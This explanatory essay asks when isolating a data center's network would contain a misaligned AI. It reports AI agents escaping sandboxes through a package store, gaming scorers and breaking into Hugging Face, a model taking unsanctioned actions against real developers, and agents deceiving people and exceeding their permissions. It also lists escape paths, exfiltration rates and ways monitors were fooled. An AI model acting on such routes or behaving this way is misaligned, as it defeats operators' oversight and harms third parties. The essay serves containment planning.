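# When network isolation of data centers would and would not contain misaligned AI

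## Network isolation and the conditions under which it contains an AI

Network isolation of a data center means cutting the site's data connections to the outside while leaving its machines powered on. Security teams have long done this to single computers and office networks after a break-in. The measure is now also part of the debate about misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend and would not accept. If such a system began to work against its operators, they might cut the data center off from the internet to keep the system from spreading or doing damage elsewhere, and to give themselves time to decide what to do next. Whether this would work depends mainly on where copies of the system run, how early operators cut the connections, and what the system can still do without a network.

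Network isolation is meant to address loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. Isolation applies to the first kind. In the second, a response plan can no longer help, and only work done beforehand could have.

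### Data centers, clusters and weights

A data center is a large collection of networked computers that people use remotely. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, describes an AI data center as a group of buildings full of machines for training and running AI systems, distinguished from other data centers by how much electricity it uses. One of Nvidia's standard racks, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 AI chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres, and its planned power demand is close to Seattle's. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

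These sites often have their own power plants as well as a grid connection, with diesel generators as backup. Plans for one data center that serves the AI developer Anthropic include 238 such generators. A power cut, meaning a stop to all electricity reaching the machines, therefore requires shutting off the on-site plants, generators and batteries as well as the grid connection.

A frontier cluster is a very large group of AI chips, linked by fast cables inside a data center, that a company uses to train or run the most capable models. xAI trained Grok 4 on the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Network isolation cuts only the lines that leave the site, so the chips stay linked and the cluster can still train and run models.

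A model is a network of simple processing nodes, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the first and most computationally intensive stage as taking weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. Engineers call this inference, in which the chips use the finished weights to compute an output from an input.

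Training an AI may require one of the largest buildings on Earth, but running it takes far less computing. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the sites able to run a system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites able to train one. This difference causes much of the difficulty with isolation.

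Below, "copy" means either a running instance of a model or a stored set of its weights. Even after every running instance is stopped, the model can be restarted from stored weights.

### Logical and physical cuts

A logical cut changes the settings of the network equipment and leaves the cables in place. Networks direct internet traffic using routes, which are entries in their equipment showing where to send traffic for each set of addresses. If the operator withdraws the site's routes, traffic from elsewhere soon stops arriving. Data may still leave the site (egress) because the line out still works, so the operator must also block outgoing traffic, usually at a firewall. An engineer can do all this in minutes from another city, for a single machine or the whole site.

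The weakness of isolating a network by changing its settings is that software controls those settings. An AI that has gained control of the network equipment could reverse the change, or make it look to staff as if the change had worked. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, describes firewalls and similar safeguards as essential but possibly insufficient, partly because an AI that has already taken significant control of resources may no longer be containable.

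A physical cut means that somebody unplugs the fiber, which no command can plug back in. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer, who calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" and explains, "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer was talking about one site whose location the defenders know, and in the same interview he called doing such things on a global scale almost impossible. Even a local cutoff requires somebody in the room with the authority to act and an accurate list of what to unplug.

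An operator who can make both cuts would presumably start with the logical one, because it is faster, and then make the physical one. Gruetzemacher wants emergency breakers designed to disconnect the system by default if the breakers themselves are compromised.

### Who can cut, and at which level

Isolation is one of many ways to stop an AI. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), groups them by intervention level, from the chips and buildings up to the software and communications that let an AI act. Each level has an owner with the technical control to carry out a shutdown order, who need not be the AI's developer. The actions available at each level range from mild to drastic. At the network level, an owner might temporarily block one internet address or break the connections between a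 great many. At the infrastructure level, an owner might disconnect one chip or a whole data center.

Under this scheme, isolating an entire site is a blunt action at the network level. Whether it is appropriate depends on the incident. A criminal misusing a commercial model may call for only an address filter or a closed account, whereas an agent that has escaped its test environment without the company's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, and more people to coordinate them. (An agent is a model joined to software that lets it use tools and pursue a task with little supervision.) Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that officials establish where the incident originates, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism, and how anyone will verify that it worked. Verifying a network cut is difficult because a successful cut also removes the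 remote view of what is happening inside.

The CSET scheme does not rank the levels, but Colgan and colleagues rank them in six steps, ending with electricity because cutting power is the least precise and most costly response.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system conceals its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
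| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection; revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials, tokens or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
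| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operators | Many private parties have to act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

Network disconnection appears twice, at rungs 2 and 5, with two kinds of shutdown in between, because different parties control the two ends of each link. At rung 2, the companies responsible for the system cut their own links. By rung 5, those companies have refused, or nobody can reach or trust them, so the authorities must turn to whoever controls the other ends of the same links: transit providers, which carry a site's traffic to the rest of the internet; internet exchanges, where networks swap traffic;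 and colocation operators, which rent out space and power for other firms' machines. A willing operator can walk from one cable to the next inside a single site, but the authorities have to find each company, show it a lawful order and wait for it to comply.

Even voluntary disconnection can fail at rung 2, because an agent with a working password at another company has a foothold there that disconnecting its own data center won't remove. This is presumably why the ladder pairs disconnection with revoking credentials.

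Lawmakers have so far focused more on shutting models down than on disconnecting data centers. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large developers to keep the ability to stop inference, end or suspend users' access, and shut a system down. For milder cases, it mentions throttling, disabling particular capabilities, and moving dependent operations to a backup. Neither list includes cutting a site's network, but the bill says an emergency order "may include" the listed actions, which seems to leave room for others. The bill would also require the company to preserve the weights and its records of the incident. Isolation fits that duty fairly well, except that the suspect system keeps running at the site where the evidence is stored.

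### What a cut stops

Network isolation is meant to stop a misaligned AI from spreading, acting on the world, and coordinating its copies. Unlike some other measures, it is not meant to stop the AI from computing.

An AI spreads when new copies of it start running in new places. The obvious way is to send its weights out of the data center, which means transferring a large file. But if a server elsewhere already has a copy of the weights, a short message may be enough to start it, so a link too slow to transfer the weights can still let the AI spread.

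Acting on the world covers whatever the system does through a connection, such as sending messages, moving money, breaking into other computers, or giving people instructions. Cutting the connection can be very effective here, because an agent's tools may run on machines all over the internet while the model that directs them runs in one cluster. Without the link, those tools get no further direction. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic failure modes, points out that other people and systems may already have acted on an AI's outputs, in which case stopping the AI does not reverse the consequences.

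Network isolation limits coordination by separating copies of the AI inside the boundary from copies outside it. Copies on the same side can still exchange messages, and copies on opposite sides can still follow a plan they made earlier.

Isolating a data center from outside networks does not stop the computing inside it. Only cutting the power or physically removing, disabling or destroying chips, servers, cables or buildings does that directly. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggested to Hall that each data center chip could require a keep-alive message every minute and stop working without it. If the message came over the outside network, isolating a data center that used these chips would also halt them.

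If the machines use ordinary chips, the case for leaving them on is that investigators can examine the system in place and the operator can restore service quickly if the alarm proves false. Remote customers gain little in the meantime because they cannot reach the model.

### Containment and neutralization

After a network cut contains an AI, operators still need to neutralize it. Containment means stopping the system from spreading or acting outside a boundary, though it may still run inside. Neutralization means removing the system, including dormant copies, so that operators can safely restore the connections. This order comes from computer security, where the incident-handling guide from NIST, the US standards body, places containment before eradication and recovery.

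Gruetzemacher applies it to AI by listing what an advanced system needs to survive and operate: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, production and electric power. Containment attacks those dependencies to keep the system from operating freely, though it may survive in confinement. Collateral damage rises steeply as the attack broadens. Of Gruetzemacher's three classes of response, the lowest includes localized measures affecting at most a single facility, the middle includes wide network disruption, and the highest includes shutting down power and production, which could itself do catastrophic damage.

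According to Gruetzemacher, lifting containment before the AI is neutralized restores the situation that existed before the cut. How much this matters depends on the kind of incident. Some losses of control are accidents caused by speed, such as when many AI agents react to one another faster than people can follow. The connection causes the problem in these cases, so cutting it may end the incident, with checks before a restart. A misaligned system that works against its operators will continue to do so after the cut, and it has strong reason to look harmless or to leave something dormant behind. The alternative to removing it is to keep containment in place indefinitely, which Gruetzemacher regards as the only surefire method, but an extremely costly one.

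### The five conditions

The argument that isolation contains a misaligned AI can now be put in full. It has five premises:

1. Coverage: every copy that matters is inside the cut.
2. Closure: no path out stays open.
3. Timing: the cut comes before a copy leaves.
4. Tolerable remainder: people can live with whatever the system is still able to do inside.
5. Duration: the cut holds until people have neutralized the system.

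If all five hold, the system's harm stays inside the boundary, at a level people can accept, until the system is gone.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists similar assumptions behind the simple case for an off switch: people can identify the danger in time, localize it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. The first two correspond to the conditions of timing and coverage. The third affects whether a cut is worth making, not whether it would contain the AI. For example, a cut that makes a hospital's records unavailable could still contain the AI.

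Coverage and timing fail for different reasons, though either failure can leave a copy of the AI outside the boundary. Coverage fails when the operator draws the boundary in the wrong place, perhaps because a customer runs the same weights, or because a rogue deployment (a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission) is on a cluster nobody thought to check. A better inventory would help with that. Timing fails when the boundary was drawn correctly but a copy leaves before the operator isolates the network. Faster detection and a shorter chain of approval would help with that. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a brief phase in which a capable system has gained its independence but still depends on computers and networks that people can identify. Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself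 up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

Some copies of an AI's weights are more dangerous than others. A backup on a disk in a locked safe is harmless until someone connects it to suitable hardware. A copy on a rented server, with a program set to launch it, is as dangerous as a running instance and harder to notice.

A hypothetical case shows how the premises interact. A company runs a research agent on one cluster in a data center. An engineer notices that the agent has been editing the logs of its own work, and within half an hour technicians have disconnected every fiber cable. No other copy of the weights exists, and the agent controls nothing except files on its own servers. The company keeps the site offline for the five weeks it takes to replace the storage. The agent keeps running for a while after the disconnection, but it affects nothing outside the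 data center.

Isolation would no longer contain the agent if any one of the five conditions in this example failed, even if the other four held. If a customer in another state had licensed the same weights and was running the same agent, it would keep running there even though the technicians had done everything right. If a contractor had fitted the cooling plant with a cellular modem for maintenance and the agent had found it, the agent could still send instructions to a program waiting elsewhere. The agent might also have sent its weights to a rented server at eleven, an hour before anyone looked at the logs. Even if nothing left the building, the agent could still act outside its computers if it could operate an automated biology laboratory on the internal network. Finally, the company, losing money, might reconnect in the third week after a clean scan, and a copy on a neglected backup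 drive might start up.

Cutting the network connection may be worthwhile even if it fails to contain the AI. In the version with the rented server, the escaped copy can no longer use a frontier cluster and has to run on whatever hardware it can rent or steal. That gives the defenders more time, which may be what they most need, but they can use that time only if they know a copy has escaped.

All five conditions must hold at once, which is hard to achieve. If each had a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all five holding would be about 59 percent. Estimates based on ordinary outages and human error would probably be too optimistic, because a misaligned AI might deliberately look for weaknesses such as a modem in the cooling plant.

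## Whether a cut closes every way out

The closure condition fails if even one path out of the site stays open. A large data center has many paths besides its internet connection, and engineers design some of them to keep working when the main network goes down.

| Path | Ordinary purpose | What closing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Internet links | Customer traffic, staff access, software downloads | Unplugging every carrier's fiber, including backup lines that enter the building elsewhere |
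| Private links to other sites | Moving data between a company's own data centers, or to a customer or cloud provider | Unplugging these lines as well, or isolating the sites at the other end |
| Management links | Restarting and repairing servers when the main network fails | Finding and disconnecting a second, separate network |
| Building-control systems | Running cooling, power, fire alarms and doors, often with remote access for contractors | Disconnecting the contractors and running the plant from inside |
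| Wireless and satellite equipment | Backup connections, sensors, staff phones and laptops | Finding each device and removing it |
| Removable media | Repairs, backups, disposal of old drives | Searching what people carry out |
| People | Operating the site | Limiting who reads the system's output and who may act on it |

Private links can make a cut look complete when it isn't. If a site loses its internet lines but keeps a private line to a sister site, traffic can still go out through the sister site's internet connection.

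Management links run alongside the main network. Many servers contain a small second computer, called a baseboard management controller, that lets engineers restart or reinstall the server remotely even when its main system has crashed. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, open-source software for these controllers, including a way to bypass the login. An AI that took over the controllers would gain a route out only if the management network reached beyond the site, which it often does because its purpose is remote repair.

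Building controls complicate network isolation because the isolated machines, unlike machines whose power has been cut, keep producing heat and need cooling. If a contractor monitors the chillers from another city, the operator has a good reason to leave the contractor's line open during the emergency. The operator has similar reasons to keep the fire alarms and power meters connected.

People are the hardest way out to list, because anyone who reads the system's output can act on it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents open internet access for a hacking test and switched off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, investigators found 19 unsanctioned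 actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real programmer. A network cut would have stopped the model from reaching that programmer, but it could still have reached staff inside the building.

### How a permitted service becomes a way out

Operators often close a network almost completely but leave one service open because the work depends on it. A common example is a store of software packages. Programmers, and AI agents that write programs, constantly install packages, which are ready-made software that other people have published online. A company can keep its other machines off the internet by running a package store on its own network and letting only the store through the firewall. When a machine requests a package, the store downloads it from the public source and passes on a copy.

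The store therefore takes requests from machines that have no internet access and uses its own access to fulfill them. This is safe as long as the store fetches only packages from approved sources. If a flaw lets a machine choose some other address, the store becomes a relay to the whole internet, and the firewall allows the traffic because the store is a permitted source. The machine's requests can also carry data out.

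A shared store can also connect machines that the operator meant to keep apart. If one user can see traces of what another has done there, the two can leave each other messages, even if the store has no flaw that gives access to the outside.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, agents in OpenAI's training runs and tests used a package store to exchange messages and reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything else. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the store, a product called Artifactory that OpenAI hosted itself, had internet access only so that it could download packages.

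In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the behavior to tasks that agents could not complete with the tools they had. On May 8 an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which its sandbox could not reach. It tried and failed to make the store fetch them. Four days later another agent left a note in the store asking whether anyone had a missing file, and other agents soon found such notes and added their own. By May 26 agents had reached the internet through the store.

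That same day, other agents misused a second permitted service, a cache that gave some sandboxes controlled access to web pages. They used it to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service, then sent a Google search through the relay. OpenAI found no evidence linking this episode to the later break-in, but the episode shows the same weakness in a different product.

An internal team noticed the notes and some of the disallowed internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. The staff on call traced the scanning to a hacking test called ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

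By then agents had administrator rights over the store, and on July 4 their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on July 5, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement without the flaws it knew about. Hacking tests resumed on July 7. The people handling the outage did not understand how significant the message board and the earlier internet access were.

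On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the replacement store failed. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than 48 hours after the store came online, agents got out by a new path.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, to examine what the agents did next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the store, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. To do this, they needed only the permissions that any agent had for installing packages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible as set and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer.

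The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and went from a foothold in one to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on July 19. It began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert and put its first containment measures in place on July 20, 12 days after the agents found the new path.

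On July 9 an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet from there. OpenAI's firewall blocked the connection, presumably because the agent did not control the firewall. The agent instead got out through the package store, which the firewall allowed as an exception.

### From a sandbox to an emergency cut

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes from the incident that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. That seems right for test environments of this kind, but it does not imply that an emergency cut would fail in the same way.

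OpenAI deliberately left an opening in its sandbox because the agents needed packages to do their work, and the company had to let something through every day for months. An operator who isolates a data center in an emergency can close the package store, the web cache and everything else at once, because nobody has to install software on a cluster under investigation.

OpenAI did much the same on July 20. It first denied the sandboxes all outbound network access, deleted the private links to the web cache and blocked the package store, which it later removed. The technical report describes no new way out after that. This is only modest evidence that the closed network was secure, because OpenAI had begun stopping the test the evening before and few agents were left to try to get out.

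A full cut earlier in July would probably have helped a great deal. The agents ran on OpenAI's machines throughout, and the report describes no theft of model weights. Their continued access to Hugging Face depended on a program they had planted there, which checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. If OpenAI had closed every path on July 11, the program would have kept checking but found no new commands from the agents.

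In other ways, the incident makes an emergency cut look harder. These agents were trying to pass a test. They left notes where staff could find them, and their traffic crashed the service they depended on. A system that predicted its operators would isolate it could prepare a path beforehand and leave it unused until the cut. OpenAI also had time to design its sandbox boundary, whereas an operator in an emergency may have an hour to draw one around an entire site. A facilities manager may ask to keep the cooling contractor connected, and granting that request would leave an exception in the boundary, as the package store was in OpenAI's sandbox.

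Taking the store offline on July 5 closed that path for a while, but the replacement opened another. Any early reconnection carries this risk.

### Software cuts and unplugged cables

The OpenAI incident also bears on how far to trust a logical cut, because the agents in effect added entrances to the network from inside. On July 19, the day of the alert, they gained administrator access to a cluster that ran OpenAI's sandboxes and obtained credentials for its cloud services. They used those credentials to create public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to machines behind them. OpenAI says this potentially exposed a limited part of its internal systems. The agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

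If OpenAI had isolated that cluster only through the cloud settings those credentials controlled, the agents might have been able to undo it. OpenAI has since added controls meant to stop sandboxes and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries, and it now enforces isolation at two separate layers. Those measures should help, but they are also software, so agents might be able to undo them too.

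AISI has tested current models against another kind of software defense. It built Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, without deliberately planting a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face break-in, failed every time.

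*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test network with separate corporate, management and research sections. Its defenses included a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network, but with no account on its systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research section. The median time and cost per run were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

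The test was easier than a real attack in several respects. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching or responding, one of Windows' stronger protections was off, and the software lacked recent patches. A router setup error also let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines at the edge. That error weakens the result as evidence that models can defeat a properly configured boundary. But specialists built this network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design, yet the router still had a mistake the models could use. An operator who rewrites firewall rules during an emergency is likely to make mistakes too.

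Software defenses sometimes hold. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI attacker blocked by microsegmentation in Anthropic test*, describes an evaluation in which a frontier model took over a deliberately exposed machine and extracted credentials from it, but got no further. Microsegmentation limits which other machines each machine may contact. The account deserves some caution because it comes from Zero Networks, which sells this kind of protection. But it fits what happened at OpenAI on July 9, when the firewall stopped an agent that controlled only the machine behind it.

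No model in these tests faced a firewall that blocked everything, so the results can't be used to estimate how long such a block would last. But a longer investigation gives the system more time to break through. If investigators need five weeks to clean a site, a software cut has to hold for more than 50 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to take over Zero Energy. Unplugging a cable leaves the system nothing to attack on that path, however long the investigation takes.

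### What a full physical cut requires

Vermeer says a local cutoff is technically trivial, which is a fair reply to much of this, at least for one site with a willing operator. The agents at OpenAI escaped through a service that was connected to the internet. If technicians had pulled every cable leading out of the building and no radio link remained, the agents could not have used a flaw in that service to reach anything outside.

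The reply assumes that the technicians have a complete inventory of the site's links, but companies sometimes lack one even for things they are watching closely. By July 23, OpenAI had a company-wide response under way, and its staff had reported that every workload using the suspect family of models was shut down. On July 29, they found another version still in use. A modem in a plant room is probably easier to overlook, since it may belong to a contractor and not be on any of the network team's lists.

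A good inventory would combine the carriers' records with a walk through every room where cables enter the building, and staff would repeat the walk after each change. OpenAI observes that security gaps often arise from several unrelated changes over days or weeks. Staff also need to keep the inventory on paper, because the AI may be able to edit a copy stored on a server inside the site.

A physical cut is easier to check than a logical one, at least for the links on the list. When somebody unplugs a fiber, the equipment at the far end loses its signal, and the carrier can confirm this by phone without relying on any computer in the isolated building. Links missing from the list can't be checked this way. A radio survey can find a modem that is transmitting, but it may miss one that stays silent until the surveyors leave.

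Staff with the authority to cut the network have to be on site at all hours, and a campus of several buildings needs enough of them to reach each cable room quickly. They need mechanical keys if the door locks depend on the network, and somebody has to know how to run the cooling by hand. After the cut, guards have to stop anyone from taking drives off site, and the investigators who read the system's output should not be the people who can reconnect it.

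An operator can rehearse most of this by warning its customers, unplugging the whole site for an hour one night, and having the carriers and a radio team look for anything still connected. The test would cost some revenue, but it would be a good way to find overlooked connections, such as a cooling contractor's modem.

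## When the dangerous system runs in a few frontier clusters

A complete cable inventory helps only if somebody knows which site to isolate. Isolation is therefore most likely to work when the dangerous system needs hardware that only a few places have, the locations are public, and a handful of companies can disconnect them. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge that shutting down AI systems is technically relatively straightforward as long as the systems stay in data centers. They expect it to be much harder, and perhaps infeasible, once a system has spread to personal computers.

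The claim covers every kind of shutdown, including power cuts, but the reasoning also applies to network isolation. If a system can run only in a frontier cluster, few sites need to be isolated, which meets most of the coverage condition. Timing also matters less, because a copy of the weights that gets out can't run outside those clusters. Both advantages disappear if the system can run on less hardware.

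### The largest sites and their owners

Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers, whose computing equipment can draw a combined 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other overhead bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The smallest sites are under 50 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest in November 2026 were Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle (about 1,037 megawatts), Colossus 2 (946) and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene (824). Those three sites make up about 18 percent of the 15.7 gigawatts.

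Sites this large are hard to hide. Epoch AI finds them through company announcements, news reports and satellite images, then checks permits where it can get them. *Largest AI Data Center* concludes that Epoch's list probably misses few sites bigger than those already on it. Most are also in the United States. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counts only three Chinese sites among roughly the 60 largest.

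Epoch AI's list is a much poorer guide to where all the AI chips are. In March 2026 the tracked sites held the equivalent of 5.2 million H100 chips, about 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, sit in relatively few large data centers. That could still be true if most of the missing chips are in big sites that Epoch AI has not examined, but the list isn't enough to confirm it. An official who wanted to isolate the ten largest clusters could find them today, but it would be harder to find every cluster a tenth their size.

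Only a few companies own the largest sites, but the owner is often not the company whose model runs there. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user. At a site under construction in New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI will use them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects that the site will hold the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s in late 2028, nearly as much as all the tracked sites combined held in March 2026. In such cases, the developer may notice that a model is misbehaving while another company's technicians have the keys to the cable rooms. The two companies can agree in advance on who calls whom, which is far easier than coordinating fifty companies.

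### Why a finished model needs fewer chips

Training is concentrated because a developer has to process an enormous amount of data and wants to finish within months. Running the finished model takes only enough chips to hold the weights and compute each answer. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one terabyte of weights fits on 13 of them, with a few more needed for intermediate results. That many chips fit in a small server room, so sites that can run a model are much harder to find than sites that can train one.

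The case for isolating a few clusters therefore depends on what makes the system dangerous. A model still in training cannot become more capable without its cluster. A finished model may also need a large cluster if it is dangerous only when it runs at great scale. Developers can make current models more capable by letting them compute longer on each problem, and Barnett points out that if dangerous abilities take a great deal of this extra computing, only large clusters may supply it. A stolen copy on 13 chips would then be a much smaller problem than the original. But if the model can break into well-defended networks on modest hardware, the stolen copy is nearly as dangerous.

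Even training may not stay concentrated. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 11,000 in two years at the slow rate and about 28 at the fast rate. It is hard to believe the fast rate would hold for two years, but the slow one is enough to put today's frontier training within reach of many more sites. Developers are also publishing methods for spreading one training run over several clusters, which would require an operator to secure the private links between them as well.

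### What agents could do inside AI companies in early 2026

The best evidence on whether agents could already escape a determined operator comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought (the working text a model writes before it answers), and shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR combined this with its own tests and public evidence to judge whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, and how well it could withstand security measures. The assessment ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026.

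METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. They could finish some software projects that take human experts days or weeks, but they were noticeably weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and predicting what an adversary would do. On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power.

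This is encouraging for isolation, because a company cutting off its own cluster is the kind of high-priority effort METR had in mind. The evidence on monitoring is more mixed. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so a real AI would have left such notes, though this safeguard lasts only as long as models need to reason in readable text.

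METR acknowledges that the pilot had limits. Any company could have withdrawn without the public learning of it, and participants could redact information about themselves. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It stands by its conclusions, and these limits seem unlikely to reverse the main finding.

The age of the finding is a bigger problem. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites two later METR investigations, one of the Hugging Face break-in and one of how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic by October, but neither repeats the four-company assessment. The break-in fits METR's finding, because agents operated without permission for 12 days and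 stopped when OpenAI made a serious effort to stop them, though they were trying to pass a test and had little reason to keep going after it. Since then, AISI has seen newer OpenAI models take over a hardened network that an earlier one could not. METR's conclusion about March may not apply to those models.

### The self-exfiltration window

Gruetzemacher sorts incidents involving a hostile AI by how capable the system is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. During the self-exfiltration window, a highly capable system has just broken free, has no backup infrastructure, and has not spread across many machines. Once it establishes itself elsewhere, the window closes and it becomes Gruetzemacher's worst case, an entrenched AI that resists control and has prepared for attempts at containment.

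An operator cannot directly observe either end of this window. The system may have been working independently for weeks before the first alert, so the window may already have closed by the time technicians reach the cable room. Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves detection out of the framework, so it includes no estimate of how long the window lasts.

Gruetzemacher predicts that an incident that outgrows one data center would probably spread to many rather than just two or three, because by then many agents would be working together or copies would be running in many places. This makes it less likely that a rogue system would move gradually from one frontier cluster to the next while the authorities follow. A system that has broken into a second company's data center can presumably break into a twentieth. So in most cases, a dangerous system confined to a few clusters is still running where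 its developer put it.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The length of the window depends partly on how quickly the weights can be copied out. Barnett puts the weights of the top openly released models at around one terabyte. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their closed models, so the table also shows a smaller file and a larger one.

| Size of the weights | Time at 100 gigabits per second | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Rate that moves the file in 30 minutes | Rate that moves the file in 12 days |
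|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 terabytes | 20 seconds | 3.3 minutes | 33 minutes | 1.1 gigabits per second | 1.9 megabits per second |
| 1 terabyte | 80 seconds | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 4.4 gigabits per second | 7.7 megabits per second |
| 5 terabytes | 6.7 minutes | 67 minutes | 11 hours | 22 gigabits per second | 39 megabits per second |

Sending a terabyte out of a site in 30 minutes requires 4.4 gigabits per second (8 trillion bits over 1,800 seconds). If the site's total outbound traffic stays below that rate, a full copy cannot get out in half an hour. But OpenAI's agents had twelve days between finding their new path and the first containment measures. Over that period, about 8 megabits per second is enough, which is less than many home connections carry.

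These figures assume that the AI can already read the weights, that it sends the whole file uncompressed, that it has the link to itself, and that a machine at the other end can store the data as fast as it arrives. In a real theft, the AI would probably be slowed by having to share the link, and it might need hours to gain access to the file. Compression would speed up the transfer. Storing each weight in half as many bits halves the transfer time, usually with some loss of quality, and Barnett cites research on using aggressive compression to steal weights. If a developer's newest model is five times the size of the top open ones, the operator has five times as long to stop the transfer, unless the AI compresses the file.

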